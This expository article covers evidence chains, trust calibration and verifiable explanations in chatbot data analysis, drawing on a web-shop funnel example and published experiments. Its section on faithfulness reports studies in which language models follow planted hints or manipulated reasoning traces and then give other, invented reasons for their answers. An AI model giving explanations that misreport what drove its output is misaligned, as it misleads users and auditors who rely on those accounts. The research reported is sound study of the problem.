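# Evidence chains in automated analysis: observation, data, mechanism, impact, and whether showing them calibrates trust

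## What the four-part chain is and what calibrated trust means

An evidence chain is an explanation that connects a conclusion to an observation, the data behind that observation, a mechanism that would cause it, and an impact, meaning what the finding changes in practice. It is used mainly in automated analysis, where software reads data and reports what is in it.

Early automated analysis tools searched tables for statistical patterns and displayed them as charts or short sentences. In *Characterizing Automated Data Insights*, Law, Endert and Stasko (2020) reviewed 20 of these tools and defined their product, the "auto-insight", as a data observation that comes from automation rather than human interpretation. Typical auto-insights were outliers, correlations and trends. Chatbots built on large language models now do similar work when a user uploads a file and asks a question in plain English,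 and they reply with a paragraph.

*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one such exchange, simplified from a real session with Google's Gemini. A product manager at an online shop uploads its clickstream, a log of which pages each visitor opened and when, and asks whether international shoppers on mobile devices run into friction anywhere. The chatbot writes Python code, runs it, and answers that South Africa stands out, and that the main drop-off there is between putting an item in the cart and starting checkout, "where 31.30% of users abandon their sessions".

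The answer gives a country, a step and a figure to two decimals. But Law and colleagues point out that it doesn't specify which pages make up the "complete conversion funnel" the chatbot mentions. A funnel is a fixed series of steps towards a purchase, with a count of the visitors who reach each step. They also point out that the 31.30% could refer to all South African mobile visitors or only to those who had something in the cart. The answer also contains no reason for the drop and no estimate of what the shop would gain by acting on it.

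### The four links

Written out as an evidence chain, the finding looks like this.

| Link | Question it answers | The web-shop case |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | What happened? | Among South African mobile visitors, the largest loss on the way to a purchase falls between cart and checkout: 31.30% |
| Data | Which records show it, and how did the system filter and count them? | Mobile sessions from South Africa, followed through page view, cart, checkout and purchase; the figure is the share that reached the cart minus the share that reached checkout |
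| Mechanism | Why did it happen? | Shoppers first see the delivery charge on the cart page, and it puts them off |
| Impact | What does it change, by how much, and how surely? | Showing the charge earlier might bring some of these shoppers to checkout; how many is unknown |

The chatbot's answer stopped at the observation, so the mechanism and impact in the table are invented. Part of the difficulty is that they are plausible. The session count gives no reason to blame the delivery charge rather than a slow page or a confusing button.

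Even the word "abandon" adds a piece of mechanism to what reads as plain observation. The log contains a session with a cart event and no checkout event, while "abandon" implies that the shopper decided to give up. Someone who fills a cart on the bus and pays on a laptop that evening hasn't abandoned the purchase. But the events that Law and colleagues describe carry a session number, a time and a page, so the evening visit would look like a different visitor.

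The impact link is just as separate. Suppose the shop has 2,000 such sessions a month, and about 626 stop at the cart. Showing the delivery charge earlier would add about 63 checkouts a month if it brought one in ten of those sessions to checkout, but only about six if it brought one in a hundred. The sensible decision may well differ between the two cases, even though the observation is the same.

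People who analyse data for a living ask for these links without using the names. Law, Endert and Stasko (2020), in *What are Data Insights to Professional Visualization Users?*, interviewed 23 users of charting software such as Tableau and Power BI. One said an insightful finding needs a call to action. Another said the mathematicians in the room want to know what the analyst excluded or filtered out. A third recalled a sudden fall in the average bill that made no sense until a colleague in a meeting supplied the mechanism, a promotion that gave products away.

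### Toulmin's older scheme

The order of observation, data, mechanism and impact is one useful arrangement, not an established standard. A much better-known layout is the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's, from *The Uses of Argument* (1958), which sorts the parts of an argument by the challenge each one meets. Hitchcock and Verheij (2006), in their *Introduction* to a volume of essays on the scheme, present it as a short dialogue. Someone makes a claim, and a challenger asks, "What have you got to go on?" The answer is the data, or grounds. The challenger then asks, "How do you get there?" The answer is a warrant, a rule that entitles people to move from data of this kind to claims of this kind. If the challenger asks, "Why do you think that?", the answer is backing, which supports the warrant. A qualifier such as "probably" marks how strong the claim is, and a rebuttal names the circumstances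 in which the warrant would not apply.

Vink, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *GroundWork*, a system in which people and language models edit the same argument, illustrate the roles with a city debating bike lanes:

- **Claim:** the city should add protected lanes.
- **Grounds:** streets that have them see fewer cyclist injuries.
- **Warrant:** safer infrastructure lowers the risk of a crash.
- **Backing:** transport safety studies and design guidelines.
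- **Qualifier:** especially on busy urban corridors.
- **Rebuttal:** not where the loss of a traffic lane would hold up emergency vehicles.

A resident can accept the injury figures and still question the warrant, and the layout makes that point of disagreement easy to see.

In Toulmin's terms, an evidence chain is a series of arguments. The session counts are grounds for the observation, the observation is grounds for the mechanism, and the mechanism is grounds for the impact. Toulmin's "data" are whatever facts the speaker appeals to, while the chain's data link means the records, filters and calculations that produced the observation. The chain also has no separate link for the warrant, although every step depends on one. To infer a fault in the cart page from the 31.30% figure, the manager needs a warrant such as "a loss this large at this step points to a problem with the page". A colleague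 who thinks that shoppers use carts as wish lists will accept the figure but reject that warrant. The explanation should state any warrant that a reader could reasonably dispute.

### Reasoning traces, summaries and justifications

Instead of an evidence chain, a system may show a bare output, which is a conclusion with no reasons or evidence, or text from the model's own reasoning.

A reasoning trace is the intermediate text that a language model produces before its answer. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) treats it as a sequence of sentences, which special markers separate from the final answer. *CRAFT* (2026), a paper on mobile radio networks, gives the order of events as a formula. With x for the input, t for the trace and y for the answer,

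p(t, y | x) = p(t | x) · p(y | x, t)

The model samples a trace given the input, then samples an answer given the input and the trace. This order allows the trace to influence the answer but doesn't guarantee that it did, so the trace may not be faithful.

Commercial products often show a trace summary, a shortened version of this text. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models* documentation, the raw reasoning stays hidden, but developers can request a summary. Anthropic likewise describes the visible "thinking" text of its Claude models as a summary, and many of those models omit it by default. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) includes a prompt for producing such a summary, which instructs a model to condense the trace to under 250 words and highlight key events and outcomes.

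The same paper contains a prompt for an after-the-fact explanation, which a model writes once the answer is fixed. The model receives a question and a predicted answer and must explain why that answer is correct, even when it is wrong. *Recon* (2026) uses the term rationalization for an explanation worked out from a known action, and says the problem is that many explanations can fit the same action. If a person orders orange juice, both "I was feeling thirsty" and "I like orange juice" fit, but thirst would have explained ordering a glass of water equally well.

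For the web shop, a trace might show the model checking several countries, trying a filter, dropping it and settling on South Africa. A summary of the trace might include only that the model compared drop-off rates by country. A fluent explanation written afterward might cite slow mobile connections, with no record to support it. The manager could read both carefully and still not know which sessions were counted.

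Unlike all of these, an evidence chain points to records and calculations outside the text. A reader can rerun the chain's filter even if the system wrote the chain after settling on an answer. A trace can accurately describe how the model proceeded even when the model relied on a filter that dropped half the sessions.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, while reliance is a behaviour. In their 2004 review *Trust in automation*, Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, whether a machine or a person, will help someone reach their goals under uncertainty and vulnerability. In their account, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances permit. An operator may therefore trust an automatic controller but not use it because there is no time to switch it on. Raees and Papangelis (2026) note in *From Trust to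 Appropriate Reliance* that people may also have to rely on a system they trust little. A questionnaire about trust is therefore a poor substitute for a record of which system outputs people accepted.

Overreliance is accepting an output that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting one that is right. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) stress that overreliance is an act, not a feeling, and their definition also covers handing over tasks that a person ought to keep. Both problems predate chatbots. Lee and See describe the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew did not intervene after its navigation system malfunctioned, and which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. They also describe paper-mill operators who undermined the benefit of automated controllers by rejecting them.

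Trust is calibrated when it is higher for correct outputs than for incorrect ones. Google PAIR's design guide *Explainability + Trust* sets much the same aim, that users should know when to trust a prediction and when to apply their own judgement. Lee and See use "calibration" more narrowly, for the match between a person's trust and a system's capabilities. They add resolution, which is how finely trust tracks differences in capability, and specificity, which is whether trust attaches to particular functions of the system.

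A manager who knows that a chatbot is right 80% of the time might give every answer 80% credence. Her trust would match the system's average accuracy, but she wouldn't know which answers to reject. To decide about a single finding, she needs resolution, meaning more trust in right answers than in wrong ones. Specificity also helps, because she may have good reason to trust the chatbot's counting but little reason to trust its account of causes.

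### Why more trust is not better trust

A simple measure of whether readers can tell right outputs from wrong ones is discrimination:

discrimination = share of right outputs accepted − share of wrong outputs accepted

Suppose a system gives 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong, and readers see them either without a display or with one of two displays. All the numbers are invented. A correct decision means accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one.

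| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Total accepted | Discrimination | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare output | 48 (60%) | 8 (40%) | 56 | 20 points | 60 |
| Display A | 56 (70%) | 10 (50%) | 66 | 20 points | 66 |
| Display B | 56 (70%) | 6 (30%) | 62 | 40 points | 70 |

Display A raises acceptance of right and wrong answers by ten points each. Readers would probably report more trust if asked, but they are no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Display B is better, even though readers accept fewer answers overall than with A, because it lowers acceptance only of wrong answers.

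Display A raises the number of correct decisions from 60 to 66, but only because most of the system's answers are right. If the system were right only 20 times in 100, the same ten-point increases in acceptance would cut correct decisions from 60 to 54. If p is the share of answers that are right, the share of correct decisions changes by 10 × (2p − 1) percentage points, which is zero when half the answers are right. Even in the 80–20 case, Display A adds eight accepted right answers and two accepted wrong ones, so it does net harm if the harm from one accepted error is more than four times the benefit of one accepted right answer.

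Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, separate the same two effects with signal detection theory, a standard method for studying how people tell signals from noise. It yields one number for the ability to distinguish correct from incorrect advice, d′, and another for the general tendency to accept or reject advice whatever its quality, c. With H and F for the shares of right and wrong outputs accepted, and z for the function that converts a share into a position on the normal curve,

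d′ = z(H) − z(F)  and  c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

With the bare output, d′ is 0.51 and c is 0. With display A, d′ is almost unchanged at 0.52, but c falls to −0.26, a lean towards acceptance. With display B, d′ roughly doubles to 1.05 and c stays at 0.

Measuring discrimination can still overstate how much a display helps. Raees and Papangelis relay the objection that a reader may accept right outputs merely because they match what she already thought. Suppose a reader answers 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly unaided, and is equally accurate whether the system is right or wrong. If she accepts the system's answer whenever it matches her own, she accepts 70% of the right outputs and 30% of the wrong ones. Those are Display B's figures, but she has not looked at a display. To separate the display's effect from prior agreement, researchers ask for the reader's own answer before they show the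 system's. They can then count how often a reader who began with a wrong answer switches to a right output, and how often one who began with a right answer keeps it when the output is wrong.

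## Deciding what a reader must be able to check

An evidence chain can fail at any of its four links, and few readers have time to test them all, so the display's designer has to decide which checks to support. Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that when a system makes a recommendation and a person makes the final decision, an explanation helps only to the extent that it lets the person verify whether the recommendation is correct.

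Their measure of success is complementary performance, where the person and the system together do better than either would alone. This is hard to achieve. Suppose a system is right 90% of the time and its user 70%. An explanation that persuades her to agree more often will move the pair towards 90%, but the system already reaches 90% without her. For the pair to exceed that, she has to catch some of the system's errors without rejecting many of its right answers.

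### The maze and the certificate

In Fok and Weld's main example, a user asks a system whether a maze has a route from its entrance to its exit, and the system answers yes. Without an explanation, she can accept the answer unchecked, ignore it, or solve the maze herself, in which case the system has saved her no work. If the system also draws its route, she can trace it to check for wall crossings. A route that crosses no walls proves the answer correct, and she doesn't need to know how the system found it. If the route does cross a wall, she discards it and solves the maze herself.

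She therefore does the hard work only where the system failed. If her check never misleads her, the pair's accuracy is

s + (1 − s) · h

where s is the share of cases the system gets right and h is the share of the remaining cases that she solves alone. Fok and Weld imagine Avery, who classifies 80% of images correctly, working with a system that manages only 10%. The pair reaches 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 82%, so even a poor system adds something. But Avery has to check every image to gain those two points, which may not be worth the time. An explanation is checkable when it lets a reader establish whether the conclusion is right with less work than redoing the analysis.

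Fok and Weld compare the drawn route to a certificate in computer science, which is a proposed solution that is slow to find and quick to check. Their example is colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two connected points match. Finding such a colouring can take exponential time, but checking one only requires looking at each connection once. The comparison is a bit loose, because a computer solves an ordinary maze quickly, but for a person, checking a route through a large maze is still easier than finding one.

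A certificate of this sort can prove only that a solution exists. A valid route proves that the maze can be solved, but if the route is broken, another may still work.

Comparisons are harder to check. Fok and Weld describe a variant with three exits, where the system must say which is nearest and draws the route to that one. They expect this to help very little, because the reader still knows nothing about the other two exits. They expect that showing the shortest route to each of the three exits would work, although the reader would then need some assurance that each route is the shortest. The chatbot's finding that South Africa "stands out" in the web shop's data is also a comparison, so the reader needs the other countries' figures as well as details about the 31.30%.

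### The record of earlier experiments

To support the theory, Fok and Weld tabulate 29 results from 25 papers. For each result, they record whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer and whether the person and the AI together did better than either did alone.

| Did the explanation allow verification? | Entries | Team beat both partners | Ambiguous | Team did not beat both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
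| Yes | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| No | 24 | 0 | 3 | 21 |

The ambiguous entries are experiments on review sentiment, logical reasoning and image classification. In all of them, the team did better than either the person or the system alone. But it also did so when people saw only the system's recommendation and confidence score, so the explanation may have contributed nothing.

The split is remarkably clean, but Fok and Weld classified the studies themselves, after the results were known. The tasks also differ between the rows. The five successes involve trivia, questions about Wikipedia, mazes and multiple-choice tests, which all have right answers that someone can look up or work out. Many of the failures involve forecasts about people, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, which no explanation could verify at the time of the decision. The table therefore can't separate the effect of a checkable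 explanation from the effect of a checkable task.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, reject the theory in its strict form. They argue that an explanation can improve a decision without revealing the right answer if it leads people to make better use of what they already know. A warning that the system is unreliable might do this. They also reanalyse one of Fok and Weld's 21 failures, an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, and find that highlighting the words that influenced the system raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points.

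That experiment is weaker support than it looks. Highlighting random words raised accuracy by 7 points, so the content of the highlights may have mattered little. Fok and Weld had already noted that in studies like this one the system far outperformed the people, so anything that makes people agree with it more will increase accuracy. The objection about warnings still stands, and "only" is probably too strong. Both sides agree on the broader pattern. Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions, in which explanations did not significantly improve decision quality.

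### What a check costs

Guo and colleagues also prove a result that clarifies what explanations are for. Let R be the best expected performance that a perfect reasoner could achieve with given information. If x is the input, ŷ the system's prediction, and z an explanation computed from those two, then

R(x, ŷ, z) = R(x, ŷ)

The explanation adds nothing for a perfect reasoner, just as a drawn route contains nothing that wasn't already in the maze. Its value to real people is the work it saves them. (The result assumes that the reader already has the input. A manager who has never seen the session log does learn something new when the display shows it to her.)

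Checking is a matter of degree. Fok and Weld suggest that a route missing its last tenth might still save enough effort to be useful. Problems whose outcome doesn't depend on anything the reader can see are at the other end of their spectrum.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested when people find checking worth the effort. Across five studies, 731 online participants had to choose the true exit of a maze from four candidates. A simulated AI named the right exit 80% of the time. Some participants saw only its answer, while others also saw its route, which passed through a wall whenever the answer was wrong.

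The highlighted route reduced overreliance in mazes of 50 by 50 squares but made no reliable difference in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25. Solving the smallest mazes takes about as little effort as checking the route. When the AI gave the same route as written directions ("left, up, right"), participants accepted wrong answers about as often as they did with no explanation.

In another version, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and overreliance fell to 0%, though only 15 people saw this version. Raising the bonus for a correct maze from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance. People seem to weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain, rather than trusting any answer that comes with an explanation.

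A simple way to write the trade-off is that a check pays when

q · d · L > c

where q is the chance that the conclusion is wrong, d the chance that the check would reveal the error, L the loss from acting on it, and c the cost of checking. Suppose the web shop's finding has a 20% chance of being wrong, a recount would catch three in four errors, and a needless redesign would cost $2,000. The recount is then worth up to $300. In the maze studies, the highlighted route lowered c, the blue segment raised d as well, and the bonus raised L.

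The maze studies are a favourable case because the experimenters made sure every wrong answer came with a visible fault, whereas a wrong drop-off rate can come with tidy code and a clear paragraph. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that they used "perfect" explanations and a low-stakes task.

Making an explanation easier to read doesn't necessarily make it easier to check. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, measured whether a language model's justification helps a rater tell if its answer is right. They divide answers into four groups, according to whether the answer is right and whether raters judge it correctly without the justification. Their score is the raters' average accuracy with the justification, and each group has equal weight:

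v = ¼ (v₁ + v₂ + v₃ + v₄)

Equal weights stop a rater from scoring well by accepting everything from a model that is usually right. A score of 0.5 corresponds to guessing. Other language models did most of the rating.

On grade-school maths problems, rewriting the justifications as numbered steps, in formal prose or in simpler language lowered the score for all three models tested. Rewrites that added information raised it. For maths, comparing the answer with the model's other attempts and pointing out where they differed raised the score by 0.02 to 0.08. For factual questions, marking the claims that a stronger model had judged false or unverifiable raised it by 0.03 to 0.09. The blue segment in the maze also added information, because the software could colour it only by using the positions of the walls.

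Zhu and colleagues also ran a study with 19 students who had passed a maths placement test. The students judged 83.6% of answers correctly without a justification and 80.9% with one. The group is too small to show that justifications make people's judgements less accurate, but the result is consistent with the one for easy mazes, where people could do the task themselves and the explanation saved them little effort.

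### Whether the conclusion is true and whether the text is faithful

A reader can check whether a conclusion is true and whether its explanation is faithful, meaning that it reports what determined the system's output. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a refused loan. "Why did the system deny me credit" is a question about software, while "why am I not credit-worthy" is a question about the applicant. An explanation that cites unstable employment may be true of the applicant but unfaithful if the model never used employment data. An explanation can also be faithful when the conclusion is wrong, as when a trace accurately reports the faulty filter that produced it.

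Reasoning traces make the two easy to confuse because they read like a record of how the model reached its answer. Chain-of-thought is the technique that produces these traces. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues found that 244 of 1,000 recent papers on the technique treated the trace as a way to interpret the model. They argue that this is a mistake unless the steps are sound, the answer depends on them, and the trace leaves out no relevant cause.

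Some traces and explanations don't show how the model reached its answer. In one example, a model computes the long side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value of 13 in the next step without mentioning the change, so a reader following the written steps would get a different answer. In another, researchers looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59, and found it combining a rough estimate of the sum with separate addition features. When they asked how it had got the answer, it described the carrying method children learn at school.

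The best-known early evidence comes from Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 arranged the worked examples in a prompt so that the correct option was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked that position on the next question, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' explanations never mentioned the position and gave other reasons for the wrong answers.

Later tests put a hint in the question, such as a remark that a professor favours one option, and count how often a model that follows the hint acknowledges it. Barez and colleagues report rates of about 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran the test on 12 open-weight models and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%, so the low early figures don't hold for all models. The measurements are also rough, since three ways of classifying the same 10,276 responses produced overall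 rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

Readers of the final answer see even less than readers of the trace. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) took 10,506 cases where a model had followed a hint and searched the traces and visible answers separately for words connected with the hint.

| Hint words in the trace | Hint words in the visible answer | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 55.4% |
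| Yes | Yes | 32.4% |
| No | No | 11.8% |
| No | Yes | 0.5% |

A word search counts passing mentions as admissions, and common words on the list, such as "source" and "pattern", are more likely to appear in a long trace than in a short answer. The gap may therefore be smaller than 55.4%, but it is probably real. In 819 cases, one model's answers contained none of the words, while 93% of its traces contained at least one.

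In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, and inserted a sentence at the start of the reasoning trace as though the model had written it. The sentence was an instruction to leave out an item that otherwise appeared in over 99% of the model's lists, in this case Einstein, and it included a reason. Some reasons were extreme, such as hatred of humans, and others were plausible, such as pseudoscientific groups having misused his name. The item then appeared in only 7% to 44% of lists, so the trace does influence the answer.

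Hao and colleagues then asked the models why they had left the item out. The models gave the planted reason in only 1.0% to 17.9% of cases when it was extreme, and in 14.2% to 70.9% when it was plausible. Otherwise they tended to give an unrelated reason, such as covering diverse fields. These figures are lower bounds, because a reply counted only if it stated the planted reason and presented it as the model's own. The questions also had no single right answer, which makes it easy to invent a respectable reason. Inventing one may be harder in data analysis.

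*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that the same model can give different answers and explanations when asked the same question again, so a single run can't establish that an explanation is unfaithful. This is a problem for much of this testing. Hao and colleagues reduce it by drawing 100 responses per question in each condition.

### When faithfulness matters

Fok and Weld argue that when someone faces a single decision, an explanation's verifiability matters much more than its faithfulness. People often reach an answer by intuition and reason out a justification afterwards. The justification is not an accurate account of how they found the answer, but it is enough for a listener who can check it. A printout of every weight in a large linear model would be perfectly faithful, but nobody could use it to check a prediction.

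This argument is convincing when the reader can check the conclusion without relying on the system's account. A manager who recounts the sessions and gets 31.30% can ignore the trace. But the argument is weaker when she can check only part of the chain. She can't verify today that the delivery charge puts shoppers off, so she may give weight to the chatbot's statement that it ruled out slow pages. If it never did, she is relying on a test that didn't happen. So even for a single decision, faithfulness matters to the extent that the reader uses the system's account in place of a check.

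What an explanation leaves out matters more in auditing. Martens and colleagues describe a lender that tells a rejected applicant she would have qualified with a higher income, a longer time in her job and a smaller loan. That may be true, but the lender leaves out that she would also have qualified if she were a man. The applicant could confirm everything the lender told her, but an auditor needs to know what else would have changed the decision.

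Faithfulness also matters to anyone who will reuse the system and wants to predict how it will behave on new cases. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) defines faithfulness in terms of such predictions. An observer sees a model's answer, with or without its explanation, and predicts how the model will answer a slightly different question. A faithful explanation should improve the prediction. The paper concludes that models' explanations of themselves do improve these predictions. The hint experiments don't contradict this, since an explanation can omit one planted hint and still help an observer predict the model's answers to most similar questions.

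It is less clear how faithful an explanation must be for this purpose. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), participants learned to predict an AI's decisions from explanations with four levels of correctness. Fourteen participants identified the decision rule at 100% correctness and 17 at 85%, but only 4 did at 70% and 2 at 55%. The numbers are small, but they suggest that people can still learn the rule when explanations contain a few errors and are less likely to when there are many.

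### Naming a check for each link

A team can apply this before it designs a display by writing down, for each link, a check that could show the link is wrong, who can do the check, and how long it takes them. For the web shop, the list might look like this, with invented times.

| Link | Check | Who can do it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Compare the loss between cart and checkout with the loss at every other step | The manager, given a table of counts | 2 minutes |
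| Data | Read the filter and rerun the count on the session log | An analyst with access to the log | 20 minutes |
| Mechanism | See whether the loss is just as large where delivery is free; if it is smaller there, run a trial that shows the charge earlier | An analyst for the comparison, the product team for the trial | 1 hour, then 4 weeks |
| Impact | Recalculate the gain under a low and a high assumption, then compare it with the trial's result | The manager | 5 minutes, then 4 weeks |

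The "who" column needs thought because readers differ in what they can check. Fok and Weld borrow a condition from psychologists who study group problem-solving: members who can't solve a problem must know enough to recognise a correct solution. A manager who doesn't read Python can't check a filter written in it, but she might be able to if the display describes the filter in plain words and shows some of the sessions it kept and dropped.

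The team should time a few intended readers doing the checks instead of asking the designers for an estimate. If a check takes as long as redoing the analysis, the explanation isn't checkable for those readers, and the team should simplify the check or give it to someone else.

Some checks, like the four-week trial here, will take longer than the decision can wait. The display should label the mechanism as untested in such cases, and the manager can choose an action that doesn't depend on it, such as running the trial before paying for a redesign. If auditors will also use the display, the list needs a row for faithfulness. A suitable check is to change one suspected influence, keep everything else the same, and run the system enough times to see whether its conclusion changes.

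## Tying each observation to the data behind it

To check the 31.30% figure, the product manager has to know which sessions the chatbot counted and what it did with the counts. Gemini's "Show code" button reveals this information, but splits it across separate snippets of Python. One computes the share of South African mobile sessions that put an item in the cart. A later one computes the share that reached checkout and subtracts it from the first. The manager doesn't program, and even a programmer has to work to reassemble the figure.

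Law and colleagues built a chatbot that attaches the calculation to the number it reports. When a manager hovers over "31.30%", a panel shows the filters, the funnel and the subtraction in plain labels instead of code.

### How the reference table works

The method replaces free-form code with a table that records each calculation as the software runs it. For the web shop, the steps are these:

1. The language model calls a function that adds a row to the reference table. A row stands for a group of sessions, here those on mobile devices.
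2. The model adds a filter, which narrows the row to South Africa.
3. The model adds a column. A column is a calculation that the software runs on every row, here a funnel from page view to cart, checkout and purchase.
4. The software fills the cell where the row and column meet. The cell holds each step in order, with its result, and every value in it has an identifier.
5. The model writes its answer and puts a hidden tag around each data claim. The tag lists the identifiers of the values behind the claim and can combine them. The tag around "31.30%" contains the cart value minus the checkout value.
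6. The interface shows the tagged words in blue, and hovering over them opens the panel.

The layout resembles a pivot table in a spreadsheet. Law and colleagues chose the functions in weekly meetings over two months with an analyst at an e-commerce platform company. They settled on four ways to define a group, such as by country or by the order of pages visited, and five kinds of calculation, such as averages and funnels. Other kinds of data would need other functions.

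The main advantage is that the same function computes a value and records how it did so. The record doesn't depend on the model's own account of its work. The record also shows the size of each group. In one example, a cell shows that a filter for unpaid ("organic") traffic yields 40,776 sessions, then gives their average age, 47.

The model still chooses which group to analyse, which cell to cite and what to write in the sentence, and it can get any of these wrong.

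### 31.3 points or 46.5%

The panel shows that 67.3% of South African mobile sessions added an item to the cart and 36% reached checkout. The difference is 31.3 percentage points of all these sessions. As a share of the sessions that had something in the cart, the loss is much larger:

31.3 / 67.3 = 46.5%

With the 2,000 sessions a month assumed earlier, the figures are:

| | Share of all sessions | Sessions |
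|---|---|---|
| Added an item | 67.3% | 1,346 |
| Reached checkout | 36% | 720 |
| Lost between the two | 31.3% | 626 |
| Lost, as a share of sessions with an item in the cart | – | 626 of 1,346, or 46.5% |

The chatbot's sentence gives the 31.30% just after it mentions placing an item in the cart, so a manager could naturally read the figure as a share of the people who did that. The manager would then estimate the loss at 31.3% of 1,346, or 421 sessions, and miss about a third of the actual loss.

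The same sentence calls this step the "main drop-off", and that depends on the denominator too. Suppose every session starts with a page view, as in another of the paper's examples. Then 32.7% of all sessions are lost before the cart, which is slightly more than the 31.3% lost after it. The loss after the cart is larger only as a share of the sessions that reached the previous step: 46.5% against 32.7%. So the chatbot reported the loss by one measure, but its ranking of the steps can only be right by the other. (The manager would also have to compare the last step, from checkout to purchase.)

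In Law and colleagues' example, the tag covers "31.30%" but not the word "main". Their format could cover "main" too, since a tag may contain signs such as > and <. Readers can also see the whole funnel in the panel. But a reader who hovers over the number and finds the subtraction correct may well assume the rest of the sentence is correct too.

### Other ways to make the link

*AI-Assisted Authoring for Transparent, Data-Driven Documents* (Piscitelli, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that links words as well as numbers to the data. One AI agent looks for phrases that the data could determine, such as "better than", "largest" and "growing". A second agent writes a query for each phrase. The software runs the query and checks that the result matches the author's words exactly, and the author then approves or rejects the query. In the paper's demonstration, changing the data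 turns "does not further improve" into "further improves". A query for "main drop-off" would have to rank the steps by one of the two loss measures, so whoever wrote it would have to choose a denominator.

*Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier method in which the model writes a placeholder wherever a value belongs, and software fills in the value from the data. The model can't miscopy a number this way, although it can still name the wrong field. In Law and colleagues' system, the model types the number itself, so the number in the text can differ from the one in the cited cell.

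Both methods create the link while the text is being written or revised. A simpler alternative is to search the data for values that match the finished text, but this is much less accurate. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues compared the two approaches on 20 summaries of basketball games, which are full of repeated small numbers. When GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote placeholders, they named the right field 99.8% and 99.5% of the time. Searching for matching values found the right field only 35.4% and 46.1% of the time. In a separate study with human readers, the placeholder links cut average checking time by about 20%.

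Asking a model to cite the evidence for its own answer isn't reliable either. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) tested this on questions about text documents by checking whether the cited passages were enough to reproduce the answer. The passages were enough in 65% of cases for GPT-4o mini, 74% for GPT-4o and 53% for Gemini 2 Flash. Newer models may do better, but the test is useful because when the cited passages aren't enough, the reader has to go back to the whole document.

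### Two experiments with citations

Law and colleagues tested whether their citations change how people judge data claims. They ran two online experiments, each with 90 people who used data analysis at work and had used chatbots before. Participants rated the accuracy of ten statements about a shop's clickstream from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate). In each experiment, 30 people saw the statements with citations, 30 saw them with Python code and its output, and 30 saw only the statements. Afterwards, participants rated the chatbot's overall reliability and their own understanding of its steps on similar scales.

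All ten statements in the first experiment were correct. In the second, the researchers planted errors in four. In two of those, they misstated a correct result, for instance by changing "1,844 times higher" to "over 2,000 times higher". The other two came from calculations that lacked a filter. One was that email brings in 45% of the traffic from people aged 45 to 70, when 45% was the figure for all ages.

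The table gives mean ratings, with standard deviations in brackets. The last column gives the result of the Kruskal–Wallis test, which uses ranks to check whether the three groups differ.

| | Citations | Code | Nothing | χ²(2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Experiment 1** | | | | |
| Accuracy of correct statements | 2.55 (0.53) | 2.44 (0.54) | 0.93 (1.16) | 40.80, p < .001 |
| Overall reliability | 2.60 (0.62) | 2.40 (0.56) | 1.10 (1.45) | 27.27, p < .001 |
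| Understanding | 2.40 (0.86) | 1.47 (1.74) | 1.00 (1.72) | 13.99, p < .001 |
| **Experiment 2** | | | | |
| Accuracy of correct statements | 2.79 (0.29) | 2.40 (0.72) | 1.11 (0.95) | 40.56, p < .001 |
| Accuracy of incorrect statements | −2.17 (1.15) | 0.03 (1.29) | 1.63 (1.05) | 57.17, p < .001 |
| Overall reliability | 0.77 (1.59) | 1.80 (0.81) | 1.37 (0.96) | 8.74, p = .013 |
| Understanding | 1.77 (1.79) | 1.90 (0.99) | 0.97 (1.40) | 9.93, p = .007 |

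For correct statements, citations and code both raised accuracy ratings well above those for statements with neither (p < .001 in both experiments). Ratings did not differ significantly between citations and code (p = .33 and p = .12). Participants reported better understanding with citations than with code in the first experiment (p = .033), but not in the second (p = .32).

The first experiment can't show that citations calibrate trust. Every statement was right, so a display that made people more accepting of any statement, right or wrong, would have produced the same ratings.

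The second experiment can separate the two effects. Participants who saw only the statements rated the wrong ones 0.52 points higher than the right ones. With code, participants rated the right statements 2.37 points higher, and with citations they rated them 4.96 points higher, on a scale that spans six points. All three groups differed significantly from one another in their ratings of the wrong statements (p < .001).

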